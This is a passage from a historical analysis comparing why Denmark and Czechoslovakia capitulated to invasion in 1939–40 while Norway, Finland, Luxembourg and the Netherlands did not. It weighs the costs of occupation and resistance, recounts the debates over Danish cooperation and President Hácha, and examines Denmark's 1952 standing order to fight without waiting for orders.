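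Norway was also harder to conquer than Denmark. Ziemke says the German planners thought Norway was too large and its terrain too difficult for them to destroy its army quickly. They meant to seize the main towns before Norway could call up its wartime army, which on paper had 90,000 men. The first landing by sea had only 8,850 men for the whole coast. Against Denmark, according to History of War's *German invasion of Denmark, 9 April 1940*, Germany sent two infantry divisions and a motorised brigade, and many of these troops could drive across the land border. An earlier German staff had assumed that diplomatic pressure and the threat of occupation would be enough to get bases in Denmark.

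Norway could also expect outside help, which Churchill had publicly ruled out for Denmark. Britain and France had spent the winter planning landings in Norway for their own reasons, and had troops there within a week of the German invasion.

The two envoys may also have made different threats when they delivered their notes. According to the Danish government's own account, reproduced by PHDN (1945), Renthe-Fink told Munch that German bombers would soon be over Copenhagen with orders not to bomb "until further notice", and that any resistance would have "the most terrible consequences". When Munch replied that he had to consult the king and the prime minister, the envoy said the matter was urgent, "not least to avoid air bombardment". This was a threat of punishment, whereas the written note threatened only denial. Harvard Law School's *Extracts from the Memorandum concerning Germany's attitude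 towards Denmark* dates the account to about 1945, when Danish politicians had good reason to stress how little choice they had been given, but the account is believable because bombers did appear over the city that morning. A French statement of 9 April, in U.S. State Department records, summarises Bräuer's message in Oslo and mentions only that Germany would overcome all resistance.

Norway's cabinet refused at dawn, before it left Oslo and before the *Blücher* sank. Being out of German reach can't explain that decision, but it helps explain why the refusal lasted. The hope of British help, the size of the country and the ministers' own convictions better explain the initial refusal. Denmark and Norway differed in all three, so comparing them can't show which mattered most. John Stuart Mill, who described this way of comparing cases in 1843, doubted that it could work for nations, because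 no two are alike in every respect but one.

### The five cases side by side

Adding the other three countries makes it possible to rule out more explanations.

| Factor | Czechoslovakia | Denmark | Luxembourg | Norway | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces | About 117,000 conscripts, some of them in Slovakia | 14,000–15,000, against two divisions and a brigade | 671, against about 50,000 | 16,000, against 8,850 in the first landing and many more to follow | The whole field army, against a far larger one |
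| Warning | Precise, but the foreign minister called it a forgery | Five days, doubted | Firm evidence the day before | Four or five days, but Koht kept it to himself | Eight weeks |
| Time to decide | Under three hours | Under two hours | Decided four months earlier | About an hour, then another day and a half | Weeks |
| Room to retreat | None once Slovakia had left | Little, and no plan to leave | None at home, but France next door | A long interior and coast | Forest and lakes behind a fortified line |
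| Outside help expected | None | None | The French army | British and French forces | Uncertain |
| Demand | The whole country | Occupation under its own government | No hindrance to German troops | The same as Denmark, then a Quisling government | Land and a base, then a puppet government |
| Trust in the assurance | Little reason for any | King and prime minister relied on it | Little | Little | Little |
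| Bombing of the capital | Göring's threat | Bombers overhead and a spoken threat | None known | Air-raid alarms | Bombed on the first day |
| Leaders within reach | Yes, in Berlin | Yes, in the palace | No, they left by car | No, they left by train | No |
| Who decided | President and foreign minister | King, ministers and service chiefs | Grand Duchess and cabinet | Cabinet, then parliament and king | Cabinet, with the party leaders |
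| Earlier concessions | Border districts and fortifications | Mines in its own straits | None comparable | None comparable | None comparable |

Denmark laid mines in November 1939 at Germany's request. Its ministers reasoned that Germany would otherwise lay them itself, which would violate Danish neutrality. Five months later, they accepted the German occupation for much the same reason, because they thought it would happen anyway.

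### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A factor was necessary for capitulation if no government capitulated without it. It was sufficient if every government that faced it capitulated. One exception disproves either claim, but five cases can't prove either.

| Factor | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker forces | Possibly | No | All five had them |
| An army not ready to fight | Possibly | No | Norway's was not ready either |
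| Only hours to decide | Possibly | No | Norway refused in about an hour |
| No room for the army to retreat | Possibly | No | Luxembourg had none |
| No promise of outside help | Possibly | No | Finland refused the Soviet terms without one |
| A demand to control the whole country | Possibly | No | Norway refused one |
| Trust in the assurance | No | Untested | Hácha had little reason to trust Hitler |
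| A threat to bomb the capital | Possibly | No | Helsinki was under attack when Finland chose to fight on |
| A decision by a few people | Possibly | No | Norway's cabinet refused on its own |
| Concessions that had weakened the defences | No | Possibly | Denmark had made none of this kind |
| Leaders within the attacker's reach | Possibly | Possibly | No exception among the five |

Nine of the eleven factors could still be necessary for capitulation. This is a weak result, because only two governments capitulated and any factor they shared passes the test.

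Partial concessions help rule out some explanations. When Beneš gave up the border districts in September 1938, he had days to decide and more than a million men under arms, and he was not in German hands. The Baltic governments accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, while their leaders were still free. None of these governments handed over its whole country at that point, but their decisions show that a government may make a very large concession without an invasion under way or its leaders in enemy hands. Like Hácha and the Danish ministers, they believed that nobody would fight on their side.

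Finland refused the Soviet terms without any promise of help, but it never had Denmark's choice between a hopeless war and an occupation that would leave the government in place. Its foreign minister did not expect an attack, and once the attack came, Moscow offered Ryti's cabinet nothing it could accept.

The earlier worked example shows why outside help matters. If a government thinks the attacker is only 10 per cent likely to keep its promise, fighting is the better choice when its chance of preserving independence is above about 27 per cent. A small country facing Germany alone could hardly expect a chance that high, but one that thought the British navy was on its way might have, even if it was wrong.

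The effect of the leaders' location is harder to judge, because it was partly their own choice. Christian X could have gone to Høvelte with General Prior but refused. A government that means to give in has no reason to flee, so leaders who stay within reach may have already decided to yield. Luxembourg's ministers planned their escape in January because they did not want to work under an occupier.

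Norway in the summer of 1940 provides a better test, because the Presidium in Oslo accepted German terms that the king and cabinet in London rejected. Both groups knew that France had just fallen, and national character can't explain the difference because both were Norwegian. The historian interviewed by the University of Oslo says the men in Oslo wanted to protect Norway's democratic institutions and avoid pure Nazi rule, and one of their conditions was that Quisling should have no power. The Danes had hoped for much the same in April. The test is imperfect, though, because the people who had gone into exile were probably also more determined.

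Being within reach did not make leaders agree to everything, either, as the Danish ministers' refusal of August 1943 shows.

Wider consultation did not reliably lead to resistance. Finland's party leaders supported a firm reply to Moscow, but Norway's parliament was more willing to negotiate than the cabinet had been earlier the same day.

### What the leaders said

The reasons leaders gave don't always fit this comparison. Norway's cabinet said that no independent country would accept such demands, yet Denmark accepted them the same morning. The Norwegian ministers may well have meant it, but honour probably didn't settle the matter, because Koht asked about a friendly government the next day.

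Koht gave a more practical reason in May. In National Library of New Zealand's *No Submission to Outrage*, he says that Norway could no longer stay neutral and had to decide which of the warring powers to join. He also claims that Germany had occupied the most important places five or six hours before it delivered the note, but this is an exaggeration, because the German ships were only just entering the Oslofjord at that time. His main point fits the comparison with Denmark better than the appeal to honour does, since Norway could join Britain and Denmark could not. At the end of the Norwegian White Paper of April, as Papers Past reproduces it, the government similarly said that the Allies had promised military help and that together they could save Norway. That promise came after the first refusal, so it can only explain why the government kept fighting.

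The spoken threat to Copenhagen, which went beyond the written note, makes it more believable that Stauning capitulated to spare Denmark the consequences of war. But Finland kept fighting after Helsinki was bombed, so fear for a capital does not by itself make a government yield.

The Czech and Luxembourg armies had nowhere to retreat within their own countries. This is consistent with Hácha's remark that resistance would be foolish and with the Luxembourg ministers' belief that rescue could only come from outside.

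### The Netherlands, May 1940

Germany invaded the Netherlands and Luxembourg on 10 May 1940. The Netherlands fought for five days even though, like Denmark, it was small, flat and next to Germany, so terrain alone does not explain which countries gave in at once.

The Dutch had some reason to believe in armed neutrality. In *Innocent Blood*, a study of how small neutrals stay out of wars, Bollt says that before the First World War German planners dropped a plan to invade the Netherlands partly because the Dutch had an army of 200,000. In 1940 the Dutch had about 280,000 men under arms, though few modern weapons. On the evening of 9 May, the attaché whose warnings Copenhagen and Oslo had discounted also told The Hague that the attack would come the next morning.

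German airborne troops landed around The Hague at dawn to capture Queen Wilhelmina, the ministers and the army command. Dutch soldiers retook the airfields that day, and the attempt failed. On 13 May the queen and the cabinet crossed to England in British warships. They left General Henri Winkelman, the commander-in-chief, to decide how long to go on fighting.

By then German tanks had reached Rotterdam and the French troops who had come to help were falling back. On the afternoon of 14 May, while officers were still negotiating the city's surrender, German bombers destroyed its centre and killed more than 800 people. The Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht. Winkelman announced that evening that his forces would lay down their arms, except in the south-western province of Zeeland, where French troops were still fighting. The Dutch government in London stayed in the war.

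The Dutch case supports the idea that the location of the leaders matters. The Dutch army surrendered to Germany, but the state did not, because the people who could speak for it had left the country. The case also shows that threats against cities can work. Winkelman surrendered within hours of the bombing of Rotterdam, sooner than his military position alone required. But he was already losing and could expect no more help, so the bombing probably hastened his surrender by only a few days. Nobody can say whether the Dutch would have surrendered if Germany had bombed Rotterdam on the first morning.

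Leaders who escaped abroad did not always want to keep fighting. Dutch Prime Minister Dirk Jan de Geer lost hope after fleeing to London and favoured a negotiated peace. Queen Wilhelmina replaced him in September 1940, which she might not have been able to do in The Hague under German occupation.

### Five cases from one war

These five countries are well known because of how they responded, and are not a random sample of the small states that have faced a stronger power. With so few cases, a factor can easily match the outcomes by accident. Suppose a coin toss had settled each of the eleven factors in each country. Any one factor would have a 1 in 32 chance of being present in exactly the two countries that capitulated, and the chance of at least one such match among the eleven would be nearly 30 per cent. The perfect match for leaders within reach is therefore weaker evidence than it looks,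 and would be weak without the later events in Norway and the Netherlands.

The factors also tend to occur together. Norway's long coast gave its army room, let its king escape and gave the British navy access. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Danish ministers had seen Poland collapse, and by May 1940 people in Luxembourg knew what had happened in Copenhagen and Oslo. Four of the five countries faced the same attacker, so we can't learn from them how governments respond to a stronger power with a record of keeping its promises.

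Factors outside the eleven may also have mattered. Bollt's list of what keeps a small neutral out of a war includes public opinion, economic ties and the judgement of the large state's leaders. His subject is why great powers attack, but their leaders' judgement can also affect whether a small state capitulates. Hitler's insistence on Quisling made it much harder for Norway to settle, and no feature of Norway explains why he insisted.

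Luck played a large part in Norway. Papers Past's *Decision to Fight Was in the Balance*, a newspaper report of 15 April 1940, says that the Norwegians had already named negotiators when two pieces of news "turned the scale". They learned of the creation of the puppet government, and that a handful of soldiers had driven off the Germans pursuing the king. The reporter was in Stockholm and can't have known what the ministers were thinking, but a different result at the Midtskogen roadblock could plausibly have changed the decision. Denmark had less to gain from luck. If the fort at Middelgrund had stopped the troopship, the king would have had more time to think, but German troops would still have been advancing through Jutland, and no help was coming.

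## What capitulation and resistance cost

The governments that yielded in 1939 and 1940 wanted above all to save lives. Denmark lost a smaller share of its population than any of the other four countries, but the Czech lands, which yielded with even less fighting, lost people at roughly nine times the Danish rate. Luxembourg barely fought, yet lost a much larger share of its population than Norway, which fought for two months.

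| Country | People in 1939 | War deaths | Deaths per 1,000 | Jews before the occupation | Jews killed in the Holocaust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech lands | 7.4 million | 115,000–135,000 | 16–18 | About 118,000 | About 78,000 |
| Denmark | 3.8 million | 6,000–8,000 | 1.6–2.1 | About 7,500 | 52 in German camps |
| Luxembourg | 290,000 | 5,000–5,700 | 17–20 | About 3,700 | 1,000–1,300 |
| Norway | 3 million | About 10,000 | 3.3 | About 2,100 | About 765 |
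| Finland, Winter War only | 3.7 million | About 26,000 | 7 | About 2,000 | None |
| Finland, 1939–1945 | 3.7 million | About 95,000 | 26 | About 2,000 | Seven refugees whom Finland handed over |

These figures are estimates, and they depend on who counts as a war death. The higher Danish figure includes about 2,000 men who died in German uniform. The Czech figure covers only the Protectorate, the part of the country that Germany ruled from Prague. Estimates for all of pre-war Czechoslovakia are higher, around 350,000, because Germany and its allies also killed most of the Jews of Slovakia and Ruthenia. Estimates of how many non-Jewish Czechs died from persecution range from 36,000 to 55,000. In Luxembourg, nearly 3,000 of the dead were young men whom Germany had conscripted.

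Norway also paid more for its occupation than Denmark did. Time reported that a British minister, using published German reports, told the House of Commons that feeding and housing German troops cost Norway $319.6 million a year and Denmark $122.2 million. That is about $107 per Norwegian and $32 per Dane. *Cooperation on a purely matter-of-fact basis* (2014) estimates that Norway provided 6 to 7 per cent of everything the occupied countries contributed to German war costs, a large share for three million people. It is less certain that the occupation ruined Norway's economy. That familiar view rests on a 1945 book by Odd Aukrust and Petter Jacob Bjerve, which *Economic consequences of the German occupation of Norway, 1940-1945* (2013) re-examines.

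| Country | Who ruled it | Territory after the war | Standing in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech lands | A German Protector, above a Czech government | The pre-Munich borders, but Ruthenia went to the Soviet Union | Ally, through Beneš's government in exile |
| Denmark | Its own government until August 1943, then senior civil servants under German supervision | Unchanged, though Iceland ended its union with the Danish crown in 1944 | Ally, but only just |
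| Luxembourg | Germany, which annexed it in fact | Unchanged | Ally |
| Norway | A German commissioner, with Quisling as head of a puppet government from 1942 | Unchanged | Ally since 1940 |
| Finland | Its own government throughout | More than a tenth lost | Defeated, but independent |

### The Protectorate

At first, the Czechs had some of the autonomy Hitler had promised them. Hácha remained president, with a Czech cabinet, a Czech civil service and a lightly armed force of about 7,000 men. Germany did not conscript Czechs into its army. General Alois Eliáš, who became prime minister in April 1939, secretly kept in touch with Beneš and the underground.

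On 28 October 1939, the national holiday, crowds demonstrated in Prague and German forces fired on them. A student, Jan Opletal, died of his wounds, and his funeral turned into another protest. On 17 November the Germans executed nine student leaders and academics, sent about 1,200 students to the Sachsenhausen concentration camp and closed the Czech universities. They said the closure would last three years, but the universities stayed shut until the end of the war. Hácha repeatedly asked for the students' release, and most came home over the next few years.

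In September 1941 Hitler sent Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Nazi security police, to run the Protectorate. Heydrich declared martial law and arrested Eliáš almost immediately. German courts and police executed about 400 people in two months. Heydrich also gave workers in the arms factories better rations, because Germany needed the weapons. In January 1942 he put a German in the Czech cabinet and made Emanuel Moravec, a keen supporter of Germany, minister of education. Hácha stayed in office. Deportations of Jews from Prague had begun the previous October, and his government had no standing to object because it had issued anti-Jewish rules of its own.

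Two soldiers sent from Britain by the government in exile attacked Heydrich on 27 May 1942, and he died a week later. In revenge, the Germans shot the men of the village of Lidice, sent the women to a concentration camp and killed most of the children. They executed more than a thousand other Czechs that summer.

The assassination was partly a result of the capitulation. Beneš feared that the Allies saw the Czechs as a passive people whose factories armed Germany, and he wanted proof that they were fighting. In August 1942 Britain declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the Munich Agreement. The killing may have hastened the declaration, though Beneš had long been asking for it. If it did, it helped the Czechs regain some of the international standing they had lost by yielding in 1939, but they suffered German reprisals for it.

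Material conditions held up better than political life. According to the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, Germany chose production over plunder in Western Europe and the Protectorate, which kept their economies functioning. This helped Czech workers but did not protect the Jews, who made up more than half of the Protectorate's dead.

### Denmark from April 1940 to August 1943

Germany kept its promises to Denmark for much longer. Stauning brought the two main opposition parties into his government the day after the invasion. Above all, the ministers feared that Germany would replace them with the Danish Nazi party. Olesen writes that they had discussed this at 26 cabinet meetings by early July, and that the Germans learned to use the fear to win concessions.

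That month Erik Scavenius replaced Munch as foreign minister. Germany had just beaten France, and Scavenius thought it would dominate Europe for a long time. He wanted to earn goodwill in Berlin by offering concessions before the Germans asked. The Danish government opened talks on a currency and customs union so close that it would almost have dissolved the Danish state. The talks failed only because the Germans disagreed among themselves.

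| Date | German demand | Danish response |
|---|---|---|
| Winter of 1940–41 | Remove four anti-Nazi politicians from influence | Accepted |
| Same winter | Remove Stauning | Refused; Germany dropped the demand |
| June 1941 | Intern the leading Communists | Accepted, in breach of the constitution |
| November 1941 | Join Germany's pact against Communism | Accepted, with reservations |
| Autumn 1942 | Replace Vilhelm Buhl, prime minister since Stauning's death | Accepted; Scavenius took over |
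| 28 August 1943 | Declare a state of emergency, ban strikes and execute saboteurs | Refused |

The refusal over Stauning shows that the Danes still had some bargaining power, though they did not always use it. The police interned more than 300 Communists. Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945* says this was far more than Germany had stipulated, and that the arrests included two members of parliament. The government also cut wages by 20 per cent in the summer of 1940 and banned strikes, so workers bore more of the burden than farmers, who had a ready buyer in Germany. But nobody starved, and Olesen puts Danish calorie consumption per head at the third highest in Europe, after neutral Sweden and Switzerland.

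Germany allowed Denmark to hold a parliamentary election in March 1943. Østergård's *Swords, Shields or Collaborators?* gives the turnout as 89.5 per cent, the highest recorded until then, and the governing parties' share of the vote as 94.5 per cent. Aarhus University dates the election to April and gives their share as just over 93 per cent. The Danish Nazis won about 2 per cent. The Communists could not stand, and hardly anyone followed the underground's call to cast a blank vote. The result is good evidence that most Danes preferred their own government to the alternatives they could see, but they could not vote for a break with Germany.

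The mood changed that summer as Germany lost ground in Russia and the Mediterranean. Sabotage increased, and strikes in several provincial towns turned into fights with German soldiers. Hitler dictated the ultimatum of 28 August and gave the Danes until 4 p.m. to accept. The parties refused, and the government stopped functioning. When the Germans disarmed the Danish forces the next morning, 23 Danish and five German soldiers died.

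Senior civil servants then ran the country, and exports to Germany continued. Danish politicians had made it clear that they would never accept action against Danish Jews, and Germany had held back to keep the government in place. Now there was no government left to threaten resignation, and within weeks Werner Best, the chief German representative, proposed deporting the Jews. Someone leaked the plan, and Danes took more than 7,000 people across the narrow strait to Sweden. The Germans caught just under 500.

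The occupation also became more violent. In 1944 Hitler ordered his men in occupied countries to kill ten civilians for every German soldier who died, though in Denmark they usually killed one. About 100 people died during a general strike in Copenhagen that summer. In September the Germans dissolved the police and deported a quarter of its officers to concentration camps. Even so, Danes had lived under their own government for two-thirds of the occupation, while Czech autonomy had been badly damaged within eight months.

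### Was Denmark right to yield?

The argument for the decision of 9 April 1940 has four premises:

1. Fighting would have killed more people.
2. It would not have prevented the occupation.
3. The occupation was milder because Denmark surrendered.
4. Other countries did not bear the cost.

If all four are true, it is hard to see what Denmark could have gained by fighting except honour.

Resistance would almost certainly have killed more Danes, but the number of extra deaths might have been small. Norway's two-month campaign killed fewer than a thousand Norwegian soldiers, and the Danish army would probably have held out for only a day or two. A harsher occupation afterwards could have killed more people than the fighting. If Danes had died at the Norwegian rate over the whole war, Denmark would have lost nearly 13,000 people instead of 6,000 to 8,000. Many of Norway's dead were sailors on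 Allied ships and prisoners in German camps, who died because Norway stayed in the war rather than because of the fighting in 1940.

Nobody seriously disputes the second premise. The third is harder to test because Germany had other reasons to treat Denmark gently. Nazi ideology classed Danes as a Germanic people and Slavs as inferior. Comparing four countries helps separate the effect of Nazi views on race from the effect of yielding.

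| How the Nazis classed the people | Government yielded | Government fought |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic | Denmark: its own government for over three years | Norway: a German commissioner within weeks |
| Slavic | Czech lands: limited autonomy, then terror | Poland: about one person in six killed |

In both rows, Germany treated the country that yielded less harshly than the one that fought. The "Germanic" country also fared better than the Slavic one in each column. Racial policy therefore can't explain why Denmark did better than Norway, but it probably explains much of why Denmark did better than the Czech lands. This evidence is weak because there is only one country in each cell, and other differences matter too. For example, about half of Poland's dead were Jews, whom Germany would have persecuted whatever the Polish government had done.

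Food is another rival explanation for the lenient occupation. Holbraad (2017) reports in *Danish Reactions to German Occupation*, a survey of the Danish debate, that economic historians disagree about it. Ole Brandenborg Jensen thought that Danish food mattered less to Germany than earlier historians had assumed. Mogens Nissen calculated from German statistics that Danish meat rose from 4–5 to 10–12 per cent of German consumption, and argued that these deliveries helped keep the occupation lenient. Philip Giltner dismissed both food and race as causes and credited the Danish decision to cooperate.

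Nissen and Giltner may both be partly right. Germany could have taken Denmark's food by force, but it would have needed more men and probably received less, since Danish farmers produced willingly for a good price. Norway could not have made the same deal because it depended on imported food. So surrender did make the Danish occupation milder, but it would have helped less in a country with less to offer Germany.

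Surrender helped save Denmark's Jews, but so did a good deal of luck. Østergård argues that accommodation delayed the round-up until Danes were readier to resist. He thinks a round-up in November 1942, when the Germans deported Jews from Norway, would probably have ended very differently. He also points out that Sweden was less than an hour away by boat, and that many German soldiers had little interest in catching the refugees. Jews in the Netherlands had no neutral coast nearby, and people who helped them had to hide them for years.

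Denmark was still better off than Norway after August 1943, which suggests that a betrayed country can end up better off than a defeated one. The earlier worked example comparing yielding and fighting assumed that it could not. If a betrayed country keeps 30 per cent of what it values instead of 10 per cent, yielding is worth 32 instead of 14 when the promise has only a 10 per cent chance of being kept. Fighting is worth 17 for a country with a 30 per cent chance of rescue, so even that country would do better to yield. The Czechs' experience after 1941 fits the original assumption better.

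The fourth premise is false as it stands. Germany invaded Denmark mainly to use the airfield at Aalborg, in northern Jutland, against Norway, so Denmark's quick capture also harmed Norwegians. Later, more than 30,000 Danes at a time worked in Germany, and over 100,000 eventually worked on German fortifications in Jutland. Some Danish firms used forced labour in Estonia. DW's *Denmark Apologizes for Aiding Nazis* cites research on thousands of companies that worked more closely with Germany than they had to. Denmark also expelled some Jewish refugees back to Germany during the occupation. According to *Rescue, Expulsion, and Collaboration* (2006), for fifty years after the war nobody in Denmark investigated in detail what had happened to the refugees.

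Much of this would have happened even if Denmark had fought and lost. German paratroopers took Aalborg in the first hours, and a conquered Denmark would have had to work for Germany too. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, report that France and the Netherlands, which had both fought, each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth of its production. The extra harm to others from Denmark's surrender was therefore much smaller than the total value of its contribution. That harm came mainly from the lost chance to delay the Germans in Norway, the soldiers Germany saved by leaving Danes to govern themselves, and the food that willing farmers produced.

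The argument supports the ceasefire of 9 April fairly well. It supports the policy Scavenius began in July much less well, because seeking a customs union in 1940 and interning extra Communists in 1941 did little to keep Danes alive. The ministers could have stopped fighting without volunteering so much afterwards. Volunteering less would have raised the risk of a Nazi government, but Germany had reasons to avoid one, since a government without popular support would have been less able to keep order and deliver food.

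### What fighting gained

Norway's most valuable contribution to the war was its merchant fleet. About a thousand ships, including many modern tankers, sailed for the Allies under the government in exile. They carried a large part of Britain's oil when the country had few other ways to get it. Around half of the ships sank, and more than 3,000 Norwegian sailors died.

Norway gained more from refusing to surrender the state than from its two months of fighting. Most of its merchant ships were already outside German reach, so the fighting did not save them, but a lawful government abroad could requisition them. Luxembourg also kept a government in exile after very little fighting, as did the Netherlands after only five days. Danish ships outside home waters joined the Allies too, but without a government to direct them. Britain seized many of these ships, and several thousand Danish sailors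 went on serving.

Fighting gave Norway a secure place among the Allies. In January 1942 Norway signed the Declaration by United Nations, the founding statement of the wartime alliance. Holbraad writes that Britain and the United States treated Denmark as an allied nation in practice only from June 1944, and that Denmark was invited to the San Francisco Conference, which founded the United Nations, when it was nearly over in June 1945. The Soviet Union, which resented that Denmark had interned Communists and that Danes had volunteered to fight on the eastern front, formally recognised the new Danish government that summer.

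Denmark ended up with nearly the same status as Norway and fewer deaths. Østergård reports the historian Henning Poulsen's joke that the Danes "got a resistance movement at half price". But this outcome was possible only because Germany lost. If the war had ended in a German victory or a negotiated peace, a government with a long record of cooperation would have had a weaker claim to full independence than one that had stayed in the war.

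Finland is the strongest example in favor of resistance. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases and lost their independence within a year. The Soviet Union deported more than 40,000 of their people in June 1941 and about 90,000 in March 1949. Germany occupied all three countries between 1941 and 1944, and the Germans and their local helpers murdered about a quarter of a million Jews there. The three countries regained independence only in 1991. Finland remained a democracy, and no foreign power governed it.

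Finland's second war makes this comparison much less clear. In June 1941 Finland went to war alongside Germany to recover the land it had lost in 1940, and fought until September 1944. More than 60,000 Finns died. Finland lost the same land again, as well as the Petsamo area in the north, and had to deliver goods worth $300 million to the Soviet Union. It also leased the Soviet Union a naval base at Porkkala, close to Helsinki.

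If the second war counts as a consequence of the first, Finnish resistance led to 26 deaths per 1,000 people, not seven. There is a case for counting it, because the lost land was the main reason Finland joined the German attack. But Finnish leaders made a new decision in 1941 and could have stayed out. The Winter War also can't be the only reason Finland was independent in 1945, because the Soviet Union left the country unoccupied in 1944 after failing again to break its army, which this time had German weapons and air support.

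The Winter War was probably necessary. If Finland had fallen in 1939 or 1940, it would have had no army of its own in 1944. The Baltic states probably could not have achieved the same by fighting, because they were smaller, had less room to retreat and faced Soviet troops on more open ground.

### The dispute over Danish cooperation

For years after the war, most Danes accepted a comfortable story in which the politicians had protected the country while the underground fought the occupiers. According to Østergård, professional historians have challenged this story since the 1950s. Hans Kirchhoff described Danish wartime policy as collaboration in 1979, though he later softened his criticism. Others showed that few people had joined the underground and that it had little effect on the war.

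Rasmussen (2003) reopened the argument as prime minister in *Anders Fogh Rasmussens tale ved 60-året for ophøret af samarbejdspolitikken*, a speech marking sixty years since the end of Denmark's cooperation policy. He called the policy a political and moral failure. His best argument concerned the fourth premise. He said that if everyone had thought like the Danish politicians, Hitler would very probably have won the war, and that Denmark had let others fight for its freedom. He also tried to answer the charge of hindsight by naming two Danish diplomats who had thought from the start that expecting concessions from the Nazis was naive.

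Kirchhoff replied that critics like Rasmussen were using the occupation for their own political purposes. Østergård agrees that Rasmussen's speech was mainly about winning support for Danish participation in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. That may be true, but it does not answer Rasmussen's argument. Kirchhoff made a better reply when he asked whether it is less moral to protect democratic institutions from the Nazis, the economy from plunder and the population from hunger. Members of the underground mostly risked their own lives, at least until the Germans began to take reprisals, but ministers were responsible for millions of people who had not volunteered to risk theirs.

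Rasmussen's principle is strongest when the small contributions of many countries add up to victory. In April 1940, however, Britain had told Denmark that it would not help, and a day of Danish fighting would have added very little. By 1942 or 1943, when Germany could lose, both sabotage and the end of official cooperation were worth more to the Allies. Bo Lidegaard, a historian who defends the cooperation policy as right and sensible on its own terms, concedes that it would have been a disaster without the underground. This seems the most convincing position, though it leaves open whether the ministers should have stopped cooperating earlier, perhaps when Germany demanded the arrest of the Communists. They accepted that demand, and so protected most Danes by giving up the rights of a minority.

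### The dispute over Hácha

Czechs have argued similarly about Hácha, though his defenders can point to fewer results. Their best argument is that he stayed in a humiliating job because someone worse would have replaced him. If he had resigned in 1939, Germany could have appointed Czech fascists or governed directly. For two years his government kept a Czech administration running, gave Eliáš cover for his contacts with the underground, and got some prisoners released. Hácha gained little for himself, and by the last years of the war he was too ill to do much.

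Hácha's critics reply that he lent a lawful president's name to an occupation he could not moderate. The case against him is strongest after September 1941, when the Germans arrested his prime minister and began executing people by the hundred. He remained president, and after the attack on Heydrich his government publicly condemned Beneš and the attackers. Resigning then might not have saved anyone, but Germany could no longer have claimed that the Czechs' own head of state accepted its rule. Czechoslovak police arrested Hácha in May 1945, and he died in a prison hospital in June, before he could stand trial.

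The defence is persuasive for the first two years, when Hácha and Eliáš still had something to protect, but much weaker after Eliáš's arrest. The Danish ministers faced a comparable choice in August 1943 and stopped governing when Germany wanted them to execute saboteurs. Their decision was easier, because Germany was losing by then and they had parties and a parliament behind them. In September 1941 German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Hácha had good reason to fear that resigning would bring the kind of reprisals that later followed Heydrich's death.

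## Rules written in advance to prevent surrender

After the Second World War, Denmark and Norway gave their armed forces standing orders to fight an invader without waiting for their leaders to decide. The orders were meant to prevent a repeat of 9 April 1940, when Germany invaded both countries. Sweden, which had stayed neutral, went further and told its whole population not to believe any report that the fighting was to stop. All three countries gave up some of their power to yield before anyone threatened them, a strategy known as commitment.

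### How giving up a choice can help

A threat to bomb a capital unless the army surrenders works only if someone can order the army to surrender. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument famous in 1960. Being able to surrender makes a state easier to threaten, even though having more choices usually helps.

How much a rule like this deters an attack depends on how much the attacker would lose in a fight. Suppose a small country is worth 100 points to an attacker that is certain to win, and that the attacker would lose nothing if the country capitulated.

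| Attacker's estimate of the chance of capitulation | Value of attacking if a fight costs 120 | Value of attacking if a fight costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 88 |
| 50% | 40 | 70 |
| 10% | −8 | 46 |

If victory is worth 100 to the attacker and a fight would bring losses of 120, attacking is worthwhile only while the attacker thinks capitulation is more than about 17 per cent likely. A rule against surrender prevents the attack if it lowers the attacker's estimate below that level. If the losses would be only 60, the attacker will invade even if it expects resistance. A rule therefore can't replace an army, but it can stop an attacker from assuming that frightened ministers will call the army off.

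If the rule is secret, the attacker's estimate stays at 80 per cent. The attacker invades, the soldiers obey the rule, and the country ends up in the war it was trying to avoid. The same happens if the rule is published but nobody believes it.

Such a rule is risky for the weaker state, which must fight if the rule fails to prevent an attack. In the earlier worked example, the state valued a nearly hopeless fight at −5.5 and yielding at 42 if the attacker was 80 per cent likely to keep its promise. With those values, and if an attack is otherwise certain, the rule is worth having only if it has at least a 45 per cent chance of preventing the attack. If the promise is only 10 per cent likely to hold, an 18 per cent chance is enough.

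There is little evidence on how often such preparations work. *Guerrilla Deterrence* (Telley, 2018) examines whether a small state can deter invasion by openly preparing for guerrilla war under occupation. Telley found no case in which such preparations had affected the outcome, so he used visible public protest as a substitute and compared Czechoslovakia in 1968, which the Soviet Union invaded, with Poland in 1981, which it did not. The attacker's freedom to act elsewhere and the defender's access to an outside sponsor seemed to matter most. Telley also warns that an attacker may miss a signal that seems clear to the state sending it.

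### The Danish order of 1952

King Frederik IX signed Denmark's order on 6 March 1952 at Amalienborg, where as crown prince he had wanted to stop the fighting at once in 1940. It replaced a version from the previous September. Albrechtsen, Bruun Olesen and colleagues (1986), in *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om ophævelse af forholdsordren*, a parliamentary motion to repeal the order, reprinted the full text. Its main instructions are:

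- Forces under attack must fight at once, without waiting for orders or asking for them, even if their commanders know of no declaration of war.
- If the forces are not yet at full strength, any attack on Denmark or its constitutional authorities counts as an order to mobilise.
- Soldiers must not obey an order to stop mobilising or fighting until they are satisfied that a competent authority issued it.
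- They must not obey constitutional authorities whom the enemy has captured or otherwise put out of action.
- They must go on fighting even if the enemy threatens reprisals to make them surrender.

Isolated units are to fight on to give others time to organise inside or outside the area. Weapons must never reach the enemy in working order, as the Czech army's did in 1939. A 1961 amendment changed some details about commanders and call-up cards but not these instructions.

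The standing order binds the armed forces, but it binds the government much less than it seems to. Defence Minister Engell told parliament that the forces must always follow lawful orders from the government, and that the standing order is a safety net for when the authorities cannot issue any (Folketinget, 1986). Schack (2025), in *Eskalationsstigen*, a memo on the law of defending Danish sovereignty, also thinks the government could presumably countermand the order.

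A free Danish government can therefore still capitulate. This weakens the commitment, because an attacker may expect that ministers who would rather yield will find a way to say so. But ministers lose their power to stop the army once they are captured, so a plan like Germany's in Oslo, to end the fighting by seizing the leaders, would fail against the Danish order.

### Norway, Sweden and the Baltic states

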